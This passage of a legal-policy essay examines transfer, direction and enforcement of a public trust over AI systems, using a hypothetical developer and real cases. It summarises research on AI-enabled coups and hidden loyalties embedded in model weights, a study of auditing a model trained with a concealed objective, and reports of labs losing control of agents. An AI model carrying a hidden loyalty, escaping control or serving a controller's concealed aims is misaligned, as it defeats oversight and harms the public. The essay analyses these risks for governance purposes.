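A buyer can therefore get much of a developer's capability without buying the developer. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up that made a chatbot called Pi, and paid for a licence to its models. Inflection remained a separate company. The British competition authority ruled that this was a merger because the team and its know-how had moved, but cleared it because it did not expect competition to suffer. An approval rule for AI would have to cover deals like this. Otherwise the conglomerate could license Pellworth's weights and hire its engineers, leaving the trust in control of a company that had lost the people who built its models.

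### xAI and Hugging Face

Elon Musk's xAI gave up its public purpose before it changed hands. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Musk set it up in Nevada as a for-profit benefit corporation that would have "a material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a public report. xAI had ended its benefit corporation status by May 2024, but this did not become widely known until August 2025.

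In February 2026 Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI. Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026) cites a person familiar with the deal who said it valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. On those figures, xAI made up a fifth of the combined company's value. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes xAI as having billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses. In its *S-1/A*, an amended filing for its share offering, SpaceX calls xAI "an integral pillar" of the company.

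Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI, so he was on both sides of the deal. The D&O Diary's *The SpaceX xAI Merger* (2026), an article for people who insure and advise company directors, cites the columnist Matt Levine, who says such a merger at a listed company would normally involve a committee of independent directors, outside advisers, an opinion on whether the price was fair, a shareholder vote, and full disclosure of the board's discussions. These steps protect shareholders from a bad price, but they give Grok's users no say over the new owner.

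Reuters also reports that NASA, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies have some authority to review SpaceX's deals because of their contracts with it. Their review covers national security and other risks, but it does not make them trustees of xAI's original purpose. xAI had already dropped that purpose before the merger, which shows that a company's purpose does not restrict a buyer if the owners can cancel it before the sale.

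SpaceX's satellites need FCC licences, so anyone who bought SpaceX, which now owns Grok, would need the Commission's approval. Someone who bought only xAI might not need it. Officials might therefore apply a public-interest test to the sale of a leading AI system only if the satellites were sold with it.

Hugging Face raises a different problem because it mostly hosts other developers' models. The Next Web reported in September 2026, in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*, that the chipmaker had agreed to keep the platform open. Anyone who has already downloaded a model can keep it whatever Nvidia does. But Nvidia could favor models that run best on its own chips, and developers who rely on the platform might find it hard to move. Under merger law, officials could make a promise of equal treatment binding if they thought competition depended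 on it. Otherwise, Nvidia could change its mind or sell the platform to a buyer that had made no promises.

### The two offers for Pellworth

Suppose the conglomerate offers all of Pellworth's shareholders $700 a share, or $80.5 billion. The rival buyer offers $560 a share, or $64.4 billion, and would bind itself to keep every current customer on present terms. Both offers are above the market price of $500, and every shareholder would get the same price.

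On the proprietary view, the board should accept the $700 offer, and Delaware's *Revlon* test of the best available price also favors it. If the directors chose the lower offer to protect the hospitals, they would cost shareholders $16.1 billion, including $2.1 billion for the founder, and could expect a lawsuit.

A trustee for the public could not count that money as a reason to sell. But before accepting the lower offer, she would need to know why the conglomerate was willing to pay more. It may expect to save money by combining two sets of data centres, or to make money by raising prices once customers have nowhere else to go. She could ask it to bid again on the condition that it keep all current customers on present terms. If it then offered $600, she could accept, since shareholders would do better than under the rival offer and the hospitals would be just as safe. If it dropped to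 $520, $180 of its original price was for the freedom to treat customers worse.

The new owner's promise also has to be enforceable. After the sale, Pellworth's old shareholders have been paid and have little reason to care whether the hospitals keep their service. The contract should therefore let customers enforce the promise and require any later buyer to accept it. An independent person would also have to approve the sale, because Pellworth's directors might prefer a buyer who let them keep their jobs. Notice alone, such as the 21 days' notice that OpenAI's nonprofit must give California, would not be enough.

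Investors would pay less for shares in a company they could not freely sell, so a founder who wanted to raise $10 billion might have to give up a larger part of the company. This cost would be largest for young developers that expect to sell to a bigger firm. A rule that applied only above a certain size, or only once hospitals and ministries relied on the system, would spare most of them.

### Publishing the weights

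Publishing the weights looks like the simplest way to give the public its property. If a hospital had its own copy, Pellworth could not end the hospital's access with ninety days' notice, and no conglomerate could buy control of that copy. Researchers could also examine the system without asking permission.

Under the rule in *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), the beneficiaries of a trust can end it and take the property if they are all adults of sound mind and are together entitled to everything in the trust. The public can never meet that test because it includes children and people not yet born. A trustee could still publish the weights if this served the trust's purposes, but she could not claim that all the beneficiaries had agreed.

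She would also have to consider the people a release might harm. A developer cannot take published weights back from someone who uses them to design a virus, whereas a city can remove vandals from a public park. Users can often remove a model's safeguards with modest further training. A release also would not benefit everyone equally, since many people would still have to rent the published system from a cloud company.

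The case for release is much stronger when the system adds little to what anyone can already download. If rivals had published equally capable models, Pellworth's secrecy would protect its profits more than the public. A trustee might publish each system once others of similar ability were freely available, and keep the newest one closed. She could also give hospitals copies of a version that only reads scans, although each copy would need guarding.

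Official approval is weakest when a developer publishes weights. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule would have required export licences for the weights of some of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted weights that a developer had already published. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule. A trust would therefore need someone independent to decide beforehand whether to allow any publication, as with a sale.

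### When the developer runs out of money

If Pellworth goes bankrupt while it owns its weights outright, the weights can be sold to pay its creditors. Whoever runs the bankruptcy will usually look for the highest bidder, and the hospitals will become creditors with claims for broken contracts. If Pellworth holds the weights only as a trustee, its creditors generally can't reach them, because federal bankruptcy law excludes the beneficiaries' interest from the bankruptcy estate.

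Lenders would know this in advance and would charge more or lend less, which could be a serious problem for developers that need billions of dollars for chips. Section 184 of the Atomic Energy Act offers a compromise. It allows a licence holder to mortgage its nuclear plant with the Commission's consent, but creditors who enforce the mortgage must follow the Commission's rules on public safety and national defence. A bank can therefore have a claim on a reactor without being free to run it or sell it to an unqualified buyer.

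Suppose Pellworth owes $20 billion. The highest bidder for its system offers $15 billion but will not keep serving the hospitals, while an approved buyer that will keep serving them offers $12 billion. A rule like section 184 would preserve the hospitals' service but cost the lenders $3 billion, and lenders would charge higher interest beforehand to cover some of that risk.

Bankruptcy courts have already had to consider how a sale affects people other than the buyer and seller. When the DNA-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, it held genetic data from about 15 million customers. The court appointed an ombudsman to examine how a sale would affect their privacy. A nonprofit led by one of the company's founders won the auction with the highest bid, $305 million, and promised to keep the existing privacy policy, so the court didn't have to choose between protecting customers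 and paying creditors.

A trust would not pay for electricity or engineers, though, and a hospital could not use the system if nobody could afford to run it. Pellworth could be required to keep enough money in reserve to run the system for the year its customers need to switch. It could also leave a copy of the weights with an independent custodian, who would give it to an approved operator if Pellworth collapsed. Software companies already make similar arrangements for their code, but the custodian of a dangerous AI system would need much better security.

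### When the government takes over

A government that nationalises a developer is another new controller, so the same limits should apply to it. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most American steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that he could not seize the mills without authority from Congress. A President would also need a statute to seize Pellworth's weights, and the government would probably have to pay for them.

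The compensation would depend partly on the control premium. The whole company would cost $57.5 billion at the market price of $500 a share, or $80.5 billion at the conglomerate's offer. Compensation normally follows market value, but the government does not always have to pay for a price increase caused by its own urgent need. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Supreme Court refused to make the government pay for a rise in tugboat prices caused by its wartime demand. The government could make a similar argument if Pellworth's price had risen because the army needed its system.

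Even if the government paid for the company, an ordinary nationalisation would let officials close the hospital service to free computers for the army, or sell the company to the conglomerate a few years later. A trust would have to bind officials too. Congress could place the system in an agency with a list of public purposes and require a new vote before any sale, in the spirit of the ruling that Illinois could not give away Chicago's harbour. The President should not be able to approve the takeover alone, because he would be both buyer and approver.

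A government might also take a copy and leave Pellworth with the original. The hospitals would keep their service and Pellworth would keep its business, so this seems less drastic than buying the company. But two organisations would then control the same system, and a trust that bound only Pellworth would not restrict what officials did with their copy. The statute would have to apply the same limits on copying, lending and publishing to both copies.

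## Limits on direction: what a controller may order the system to do

Rules on transfer determine who may control an AI system, but a person who gained control properly can still abuse it. Pellworth's chief executive did so when he had an engineer tell the system to favor him and conceal it. For more than 250 years, English courts have dealt with similar abuses by considering why someone used a power, as well as whether the wording of the power allowed that use.

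### Powers used for the wrong reason

Suppose the deed that makes the aunt trustee of her niece's field also lets her spend the rent on the girl's schooling. She picks an expensive school because its head has promised the aunt's son a free place. The deed allows the payment, but a court could cancel it. Lawyers call this "fraud on a power", even if nobody lied. In *Vatcher v Paull* (1915), Lord Parker explained that the phrase means only that someone has used a power for a purpose that the document creating it does not justify. The law firm Ogier notes that the doctrine can cover almost any power a trustee has, including the powers to appoint new trustees and to amend the trust.

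The same rule applies to company directors. In the UK Supreme Court case *Eclairs Group Ltd v JKX Oil & Gas plc* (2015), an oil company's board believed that two investors with 39% of the shares were trying to take control cheaply. The company's articles let the board suspend the votes of shareholders who gave false answers about who had an interest in their shares. The board used this power six days before the annual meeting. The trial judge accepted that the directors honestly wanted to help the company, but found that most of them had used the power to win the vote rather than to get information. The Supreme Court cancelled the suspension. Lord Sumption said that directors can abuse a power by doing something its wording clearly allows.

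The courts of Delaware, Pellworth's home state, take a similar approach. In *Schnell v. Chris-Craft* (1971), they stopped directors from holding an annual meeting early to defeat rebel shareholders, even though the company's bylaws let the directors choose the date.

People often act for several reasons at once. Lord Sumption would cancel a decision if the directors would not have made it without the improper reason, even if they also had good reasons. Lord Hodge agreed, but the other three judges left the point open. Lord Sumption also suggested that courts might be stricter when the decision-maker had a personal interest.

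A trustee must avoid self-dealing and must also make her own decisions. In *Turner v Turner* (1984), the trustees had for years signed whatever the man who set up the trust put in front of them, without realising that they had a choice. An English court set aside the gifts they had approved. But a board may bind itself by a contract that it honestly thinks is good for the company, as the Court of Appeal held in *Fulham Football Club v Cabra Estates* (1992). A developer can therefore promise a customer years of service without improperly giving up its judgment.

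### Four tests for an instruction

These rules suggest four tests for any instruction a controller gives an AI system. The table applies them to three instructions that users cannot see, assuming Pellworth holds its system in trust.

| Test | What the controller must show | A filter that blocks help with designing viruses | Recommending Pellworth's own software to hospitals | Leaning the chief executive's way |
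|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The instruction serves the purpose of the power | Passes | Fails, unless the software is better for patients | Fails |
| Beneficiary | Those who gain are the people the power exists to serve | Passes: the public gains | Fails if only Pellworth gains | Fails: he gains |
| Disclosure | He would explain it to the people it affects or, if publicity is dangerous, to an independent reviewer | Passes if a reviewer sees the details | Passes only if hospitals learn of it | Fails |
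| Authority | Whoever was entitled to decide did so, using their own judgment | Passes if the board gave safety staff this job | Passes if the board approved it | Fails, and the board could approve it only on the company's behalf |

The filter shows that there can be a good reason for secrecy, since people could find ways round the blocked questions more easily if Pellworth published the exact list. The proprietary and trust views differ most on the software recommendation. On the proprietary view, an owner may advertise its own products as long as it does not deceive anyone, so telling the hospitals would be enough. A trustee would also need a reason related to the patients.

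The chief executive might say that newspapers treat him unfairly and that he only wants balance. Lord Sumption's test offers a way to check this. If the chief executive had only wanted balance, he would have told the system to treat accusations against any living person with care, and he would have had no reason to mention the officials investigating him. Nobody at Pellworth would have written the instruction if he had not wanted to protect himself.

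Something similar happened in February 2025, when users of xAI's chatbot Grok found a standing instruction to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. By that account, the instruction failed the test of authority, but it would have failed the tests of purpose and beneficiary even if Musk had approved it. Users found the instruction because Grok would repeat its instructions when asked, which Pellworth's system is instructed not to do.

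The purpose of a power is harder to identify when nobody has written it down. According to Lord Sumption, a court then infers it from the problem the power was meant to solve, the terms of the document and the business setting. This is easy enough for a system that checks benefit claims, but harder for a general system, which does thousands of jobs its makers never thought of. In his 2019 lecture *Fraud on a Power*, the British judge Lord Sales treats this as a difficulty for any statute, contract or trust meant to govern an unknown future.

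Courts also act after the event. In the JKX case, the company let the investors vote provisionally while the judges decided whether the votes would count. No judge could undo the effect of a million slanted answers that voters and patients had already read, so it matters a good deal whether anyone can stop an improper instruction before the system carries it out.

### When no employee has to agree

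Pellworth's chief executive needed the help of an engineer, who could have refused or told a journalist. Rulers need the same kind of cooperation from many more people. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers held back, and legislators got in and voted to end martial law within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

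*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the nonprofit Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group no longer needs those people's consent. The paper describes three routes to a coup. A head of state could replace staff with systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone who helps build a system could give it a hidden loyalty, so that it appears neutral but serves one person when it matters. Or a few people inside a company or government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack on a scale nobody else could match.

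A hidden loyalty would be worse than the chief executive's instruction because it would lie somewhere in the system's weights, and there might be no written order for an investigator to find. If developers use their present systems to help train the next ones, a system with a hidden loyalty could also pass it on to its successors.

Davidson and his co-authors propose several safeguards. Developers and governments should agree on rules that forbid AI systems from helping with a coup, whoever gives the order, and should train the systems to follow those rules. Independent auditors should check the systems for hidden loyalties. Developers should guard their systems against tampering by their own senior staff and tell outsiders what the systems can do. They should also give several institutions access to the strongest systems, so that no single office has a monopoly. Armed forces should buy AI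 from more than one supplier.

Human refusal has never been very reliable, which weakens the argument. Plenty of soldiers have fired on crowds when told to, and an engineer who needs the job may well add the line of text. A system that always refused certain orders could do better than frightened people. But its refusal would depend on its training, and the person who wants the coup may control that.

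### Systems that refuse unlawful orders

The law is an obvious source of rules for such a system. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in high-stakes work, especially in government, should be loyal to the people they serve only as far as the law allows. They want developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders and use only legal means to carry out legal ones. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains, they start from the law of agency, which developed on the assumption that human agents have their own duty to obey the law and answer for breaking it.

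Without such training, O'Keefe and colleagues expect some agents to become "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would harm their employer more than it helped. In one of their examples, a prisoner needs medicine every day to save his sight. A warden he has annoyed forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, and the prisoner goes blind. He can sue a human warden. But if an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, he may have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a legal person, the medical staff were deceived, and some states are immune from such claims. The threat of punishment, which restrains many human officials, would not deter the agent.

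They prefer the law to values that a developer chooses. In early 2024, Google's Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and critics accused the company of imposing its employees' politics on everyone. Legislatures pass laws in public, judges settle disputes about what they mean, and voters can have them changed. A rule written by Pellworth's staff has none of these advantages.

The strongest objection is that a law-following system would also follow bad laws. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required officials to return people who had escaped from slavery, and fined citizens who hid them. Many northerners broke it, but a perfectly obedient system would have helped to catch the fugitives. The danger is greater if people who want to misuse the system can also change or interpret the law. In 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the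 executive branch, advised the CIA that it could legally waterboard a prisoner. A system that relied on the office's opinions would have treated the waterboarding as legal.

O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress could require government AI agents to refuse an interpretation of the law that the president had issued, and leave the question open. An agent could instead predict what a court would decide, provided that it did not count on bribing the judge or hiding evidence. But some questions about presidential power never reach a court. And if one district judge could change how every law-following agent behaved, people would put great pressure on that judge, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest panels of judges chosen at random from around the country. They also doubt that agents should obey every law, since legal systems partly develop through disobedience, and they do not want the law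 to be the only limit on AI.

The law can also be too permissive. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions that are harmless when a person does them become harmful when an AI system does them at superhuman speed or on a huge scale. For example, a police officer may read a stranger's public posts. A system that read everyone's posts every day and matched them with location records would give the police a power that no legislature had considered when it left officers free to read posts.

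*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) records further criticisms from lawyers and computer scientists who met in Cambridge. One was that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits. Another was that somebody has to decide whether an agent follows a statute's literal wording or its purpose, and that choice would then apply everywhere at once. Some participants feared that putting legal duties on AI agents would draw attention away from the companies that build them.

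Workshop participants also discussed building the trust view into the system by giving it a fiduciary duty to the general public, or even to the Constitution. This duty would rule out the chief executive's instruction, which a law-following system might carry out because slanting an answer in one's own favour is often legal. But somebody would have to train the system to recognise the public's interest, and people disagree about whose interests count. Obedience to law works better as a minimum, since it would prevent the forged doctor's note and relies less on the developer's own judgment.

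### Claude's constitution and the Model Spec

Developers already write down how their systems should behave. Anthropic published a "constitution" for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it first published in 2024 and had revised several times by December 2025. Either document could work like the mandate of a public office if it also bound the company that wrote it.

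Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. People who seize power this way have always needed the help of many others, and Claude is to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining it by a fair process, whether courts or elections can still check it, and whether they are acting openly. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control of society is one of a short list of things that Claude must never do.

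Claude is supposed to withdraw its help and become passive if it has strong evidence that somebody has stolen its weights or that Anthropic's official decision-makers are engaged in extreme misconduct. Even then, it should not lie, sabotage the work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist being shut down or retrained. Anthropic accepts this limit because nobody can yet verify that an AI system's judgment is good enough to justify resistance. The drawback is that a corrupt controller could retrain the system until it stopped refusing.

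The constitution also covers a case like the chief executive's instruction. Anthropic wants Claude to weigh the legal, financial and reputational harm that its own conduct could do to the company, but otherwise to give the company's interests no special weight in its answers. If Claude would help a journalist with a critical story about another company, it should give the same help with one about Anthropic.

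OpenAI ranks instructions by who gave them. Top-level rules come from the Model Spec itself, and neither businesses that build on OpenAI's models nor users can override them. OpenAI states that nobody may use its models for mass surveillance or persecution, or to undermine participation in civic life. It also tells the models not to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. But it presents the bans as its own commitments about how it will deploy its models. The December 2025 version of the Model Spec has no counterpart to Anthropic's plain statement that its model should refuse Anthropic itself.

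Each company can amend its own document without anyone's consent. Anthropic asks its models for comments on the constitution, and in 2025 OpenAI surveyed about a thousand people around the world on how its models should behave and made some changes in response. If the constitution were a trust deed, Anthropic could amend it only for a proper purpose, and a court could cancel a change made to please a large customer. As things stand, Anthropic could drop the passage about its own misconduct. It has also said that the constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it, so a customer with a specialised model cannot assume that the published rules apply.

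Outsiders can test whether the public versions of Claude and ChatGPT behave as their makers promise, for instance by asking the same question about the developer and about a rival. They cannot easily find a hidden loyalty that affects a model's behavior only on rare occasions. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a concealed aim, then asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model as any customer can, failed. The aim was fairly mild, and nobody had used a state's resources to hide it from expert auditors, so finding a real hidden loyalty could be harder even with full access.

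### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In July 2025 Anthropic won a contract worth up to $200 million with the U.S. Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to nearly all military uses but insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved.

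The department answered that it had no plans to do either, that existing law and policy already dealt with both, and that a supplier could not have a say in military operations. It spoke for the public as the agency of an elected government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claimed to be defending democratic values. He argued that today's systems were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with surveillance. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* describes this kind of gap in the law, and "any lawful use" would leave it open.

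Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February and threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry. After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems. The same day, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department. OpenAI accepted all lawful uses but said that the contract and its own technical controls ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. After criticism, it added more explicit wording on surveillance.

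Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin blocked Trump's order and one of the designations. She found that the government was probably punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and noted that the department could simply have stopped using Claude. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation, giving more weight to the military's freedom to choose its suppliers during a war than to one company's financial losses.

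Both orders were interim. Together they left Anthropic shut out of Defense Department contracts but able to sell to other agencies while the cases went on. Neither order settled whether a developer or the government should decide how the military uses AI.

### Who should have the last word

People who side with the government can point out that nobody elected Amodei, whereas voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off money for a weapon, and generals answer for what their forces do. If every supplier could add its own conditions, a handful of executives would be making defence policy. Commanders also need to know that a system will work. The Cambridge workshop noted that an autonomous weapon which wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target could endanger the soldiers who depend on it.

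The opposing view is that a trustee must refuse an improper order, whoever gives it. Officials hold their powers for purposes set by law, so an official who will not explain his purpose has not shown that he is acting within his office. A supplier that agrees in advance to every lawful use also gives up its judgment about uses that nobody has yet imagined, rather like the trustees in *Turner v Turner*. The comparison is imperfect, because the board of an ordinary company may agree to such terms if it thinks the contract is worthwhile. Anthropic's refusal also did not stop the government from doing anything, since the department could buy from a rival, as it did, or ask Congress for a law.

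The government has a stronger case against a developer that refuses to supply a capability when no other developer can supply it. A refusal is an exercise of conscience if the government can turn to other developers, but a sole supplier's refusal is a veto over the elected government. In that case, Congress has a better claim than the developer to decide.

The government that wants an unrestricted copy of Pellworth's system has asked for more than the Defense Department did. It wants the system itself, which Pellworth could not check or withdraw afterwards. It will not say what the copy is for, so the demand fails the test of disclosure, and nobody can yet apply the tests of purpose and beneficiary. Officials may have good reasons not to explain themselves in public, but they could still tell a judge or a committee of the legislature in private.

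Secret review has failed before. From 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which usually heard only the government's side, let the National Security Agency collect records of most Americans' phone calls. In 2015 an ordinary appeals court ruled that the statute the government relied on had never authorised this. Congress then provided for independent lawyers to argue the other side in important cases. A judge reviewing the demand for Pellworth's system would also need to hear from an independent lawyer.

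If a legislature permits a particular use by statute, with limits, and the courts uphold the statute, a trustee should normally comply even if she would have voted against it. Her job is to keep the power within its purposes, not to replace the public's judgment with her own. Under trust law, a trustee who honestly does not know whether she may do something can ask the court for directions before she acts, and if she has told it everything relevant, she is safe in following its answer. Pellworth holds nothing in trust, so it has no such court to ask and must either hand over the copy or refuse and wait for the officials to come and take the weights.

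## Who can enforce a public trust over AI

If a statute made Pellworth hold its AI system in trust for the public, someone would still have to sue the firm when it broke the terms. A child can sue an aunt who holds property in trust for her and keeps the rent. But a duty to the whole public gives each person only a tiny stake, and judges are reluctant to let everybody sue. The people who know most about a breach also usually work for the firm.

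### Attorneys general

An attorney general can sue on the public's behalf without having been harmed personally, and can subpoena documents before deciding whether to sue. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used both powers against OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. On 16 November he sued the nonprofit and its company over the July attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that it had them under strict control.

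A subpoena does not always produce much information. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but Bonta claims that the company otherwise sent him mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI said that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had dealt constructively with his office.

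Bonta is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Neither law depends on whether a company holds anything in trust, and he writes that AI developers must act safely "like any business". He could bring the same kind of case against Pellworth.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures Following* reports that he wants injunctions, the return of money, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the judge counted misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on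 more than 200,000 separate violations.

Nobody can make an attorney general sue. Attorneys general have other cases, may want to run for higher office, and may not want to drive a large employer out of their state. Delaware also raises a good part of its budget from the companies that incorporate there. Several states can act independently, which helps. At least eight were already suing OpenAI over harm they blame on its chatbot, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

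### Members of the public

Federal courts turn away plaintiffs who cannot show an injury of their own that a ruling would remedy, as Tamlyn Hunt could not in his case against OpenAI. State courts can be less strict, but in charity cases they usually leave enforcement to the attorney general, partly to keep charities from spending their money defending lawsuits.

An exception lets people with a special interest in a charity sue. In *Hooker v. Edes Home* (1990), elderly widows challenged a plan to close a charitable home in Washington, D.C., meant for poor, elderly widows from Georgetown. The court let them sue because they belonged to a small and clearly defined group, and because closing the home was a much bigger step than the trustees' routine decisions. Courts also consider whether the trustees seem to have acted in bad faith and whether the attorney general is doing anything about it.

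If a trust over Pellworth's system named the patients of certain hospitals as its beneficiaries, a few of them might be able to sue to stop the conglomerate from closing the hospital service. A suit over a price rise alone would probably fail. A trust for "humanity" covers everyone, so nobody could use the exception just by being human.

A charity's own directors can often sue as well. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court let a minority of a college's trustees challenge the majority's plan to stop teaching osteopathy and switch to conventional medicine. Directors see the board's papers, so they can find out about a breach that outsiders such as patients would miss. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted in some form, also allows a trust deed or a court to appoint someone to enforce a purpose trust.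 That person would need a budget and a right to see the AI developer's records.

Without such a right, a member of the public may never find out that she has a case. American plaintiffs can usually demand a company's internal documents only after a judge finds their allegations plausible. The woman whose benefit claim Pellworth's system flagged would need evidence of a hidden rule before she could demand the documents that contain it.

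### Shareholders

Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can sue to enforce its balancing duty, and Delaware's minimum holding of $2 million in shares is low for a large listed company. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, that is about 24,100 shares, or roughly a millionth of a company worth $2 trillion. A pension fund or a campaigning charity could afford them, but it would generally have to buy them before the decision it wanted to challenge, because a shareholder who sues on the company's behalf must have owned shares at the time.

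The company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. A shareholder with a proper purpose can also demand minutes and papers that went to the board, though amendments in 2025 made it harder to get informal records such as emails. The board's papers would not mention that some AI agents had escaped if staff never told the board.

These cases are also hard to win, because directors of a Delaware PBC satisfy the balancing duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that some person of sound judgment could approve. A shareholder may win against a board that never considered the public, but will seldom win against one that considered it and chose profit. Most shareholders would also prefer the profit. Pellworth is an ordinary corporation, so its shareholders cannot bring this kind of case.

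### Regulators

The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the AI industry. The Commission can order companies to hand over documents and can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but it has no general power to decide whether a developer is serving the public well. It is also exposed to politics. President Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025, so a company with allies in the White House may have less reason to fear it.

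The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has much stronger powers of inspection. It stations inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants, and the operator must give them free office space and the same immediate access that its own employees have. The operator may not warn staff that an inspector is on the way. Congress could give similar powers to a regulator of AI developers. The regulator would still need people who understood the models, and those people could earn much more working for the developers.

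### Auditors who need an invitation

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to admit "embedded" outside evaluators, with access that sounds like a nuclear inspector's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help criminals or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

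In October it gave this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models. OpenAI followed in November with four evaluators, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will look at OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards.

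METR's reported terms at Anthropic are more generous than Apollo's at OpenAI. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the METR terms, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describe the Apollo terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
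|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Material on agreed claims, models and periods |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds because sharing it is impractical, insecure or a threat to its intellectual property |
| Staff | METR had asked developers to allow private interviews | Employees whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names |
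| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly | Apollo can publish its own conclusions and explain the limits on its work, but OpenAI can restrict the evidence it cites |

OpenAI has also agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unflattering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the four evaluators but concludes that their terms give them less than the employee-level access Altman promised.

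Even limited access can reveal things that a test of the finished product cannot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before its release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. But evaluators depend on the companies they examine, which choose them and set the terms. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture for one evaluation, and Tom's Guide notes that the two already run a joint business group. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that concealed Enron's debts. Congress later banned auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit.

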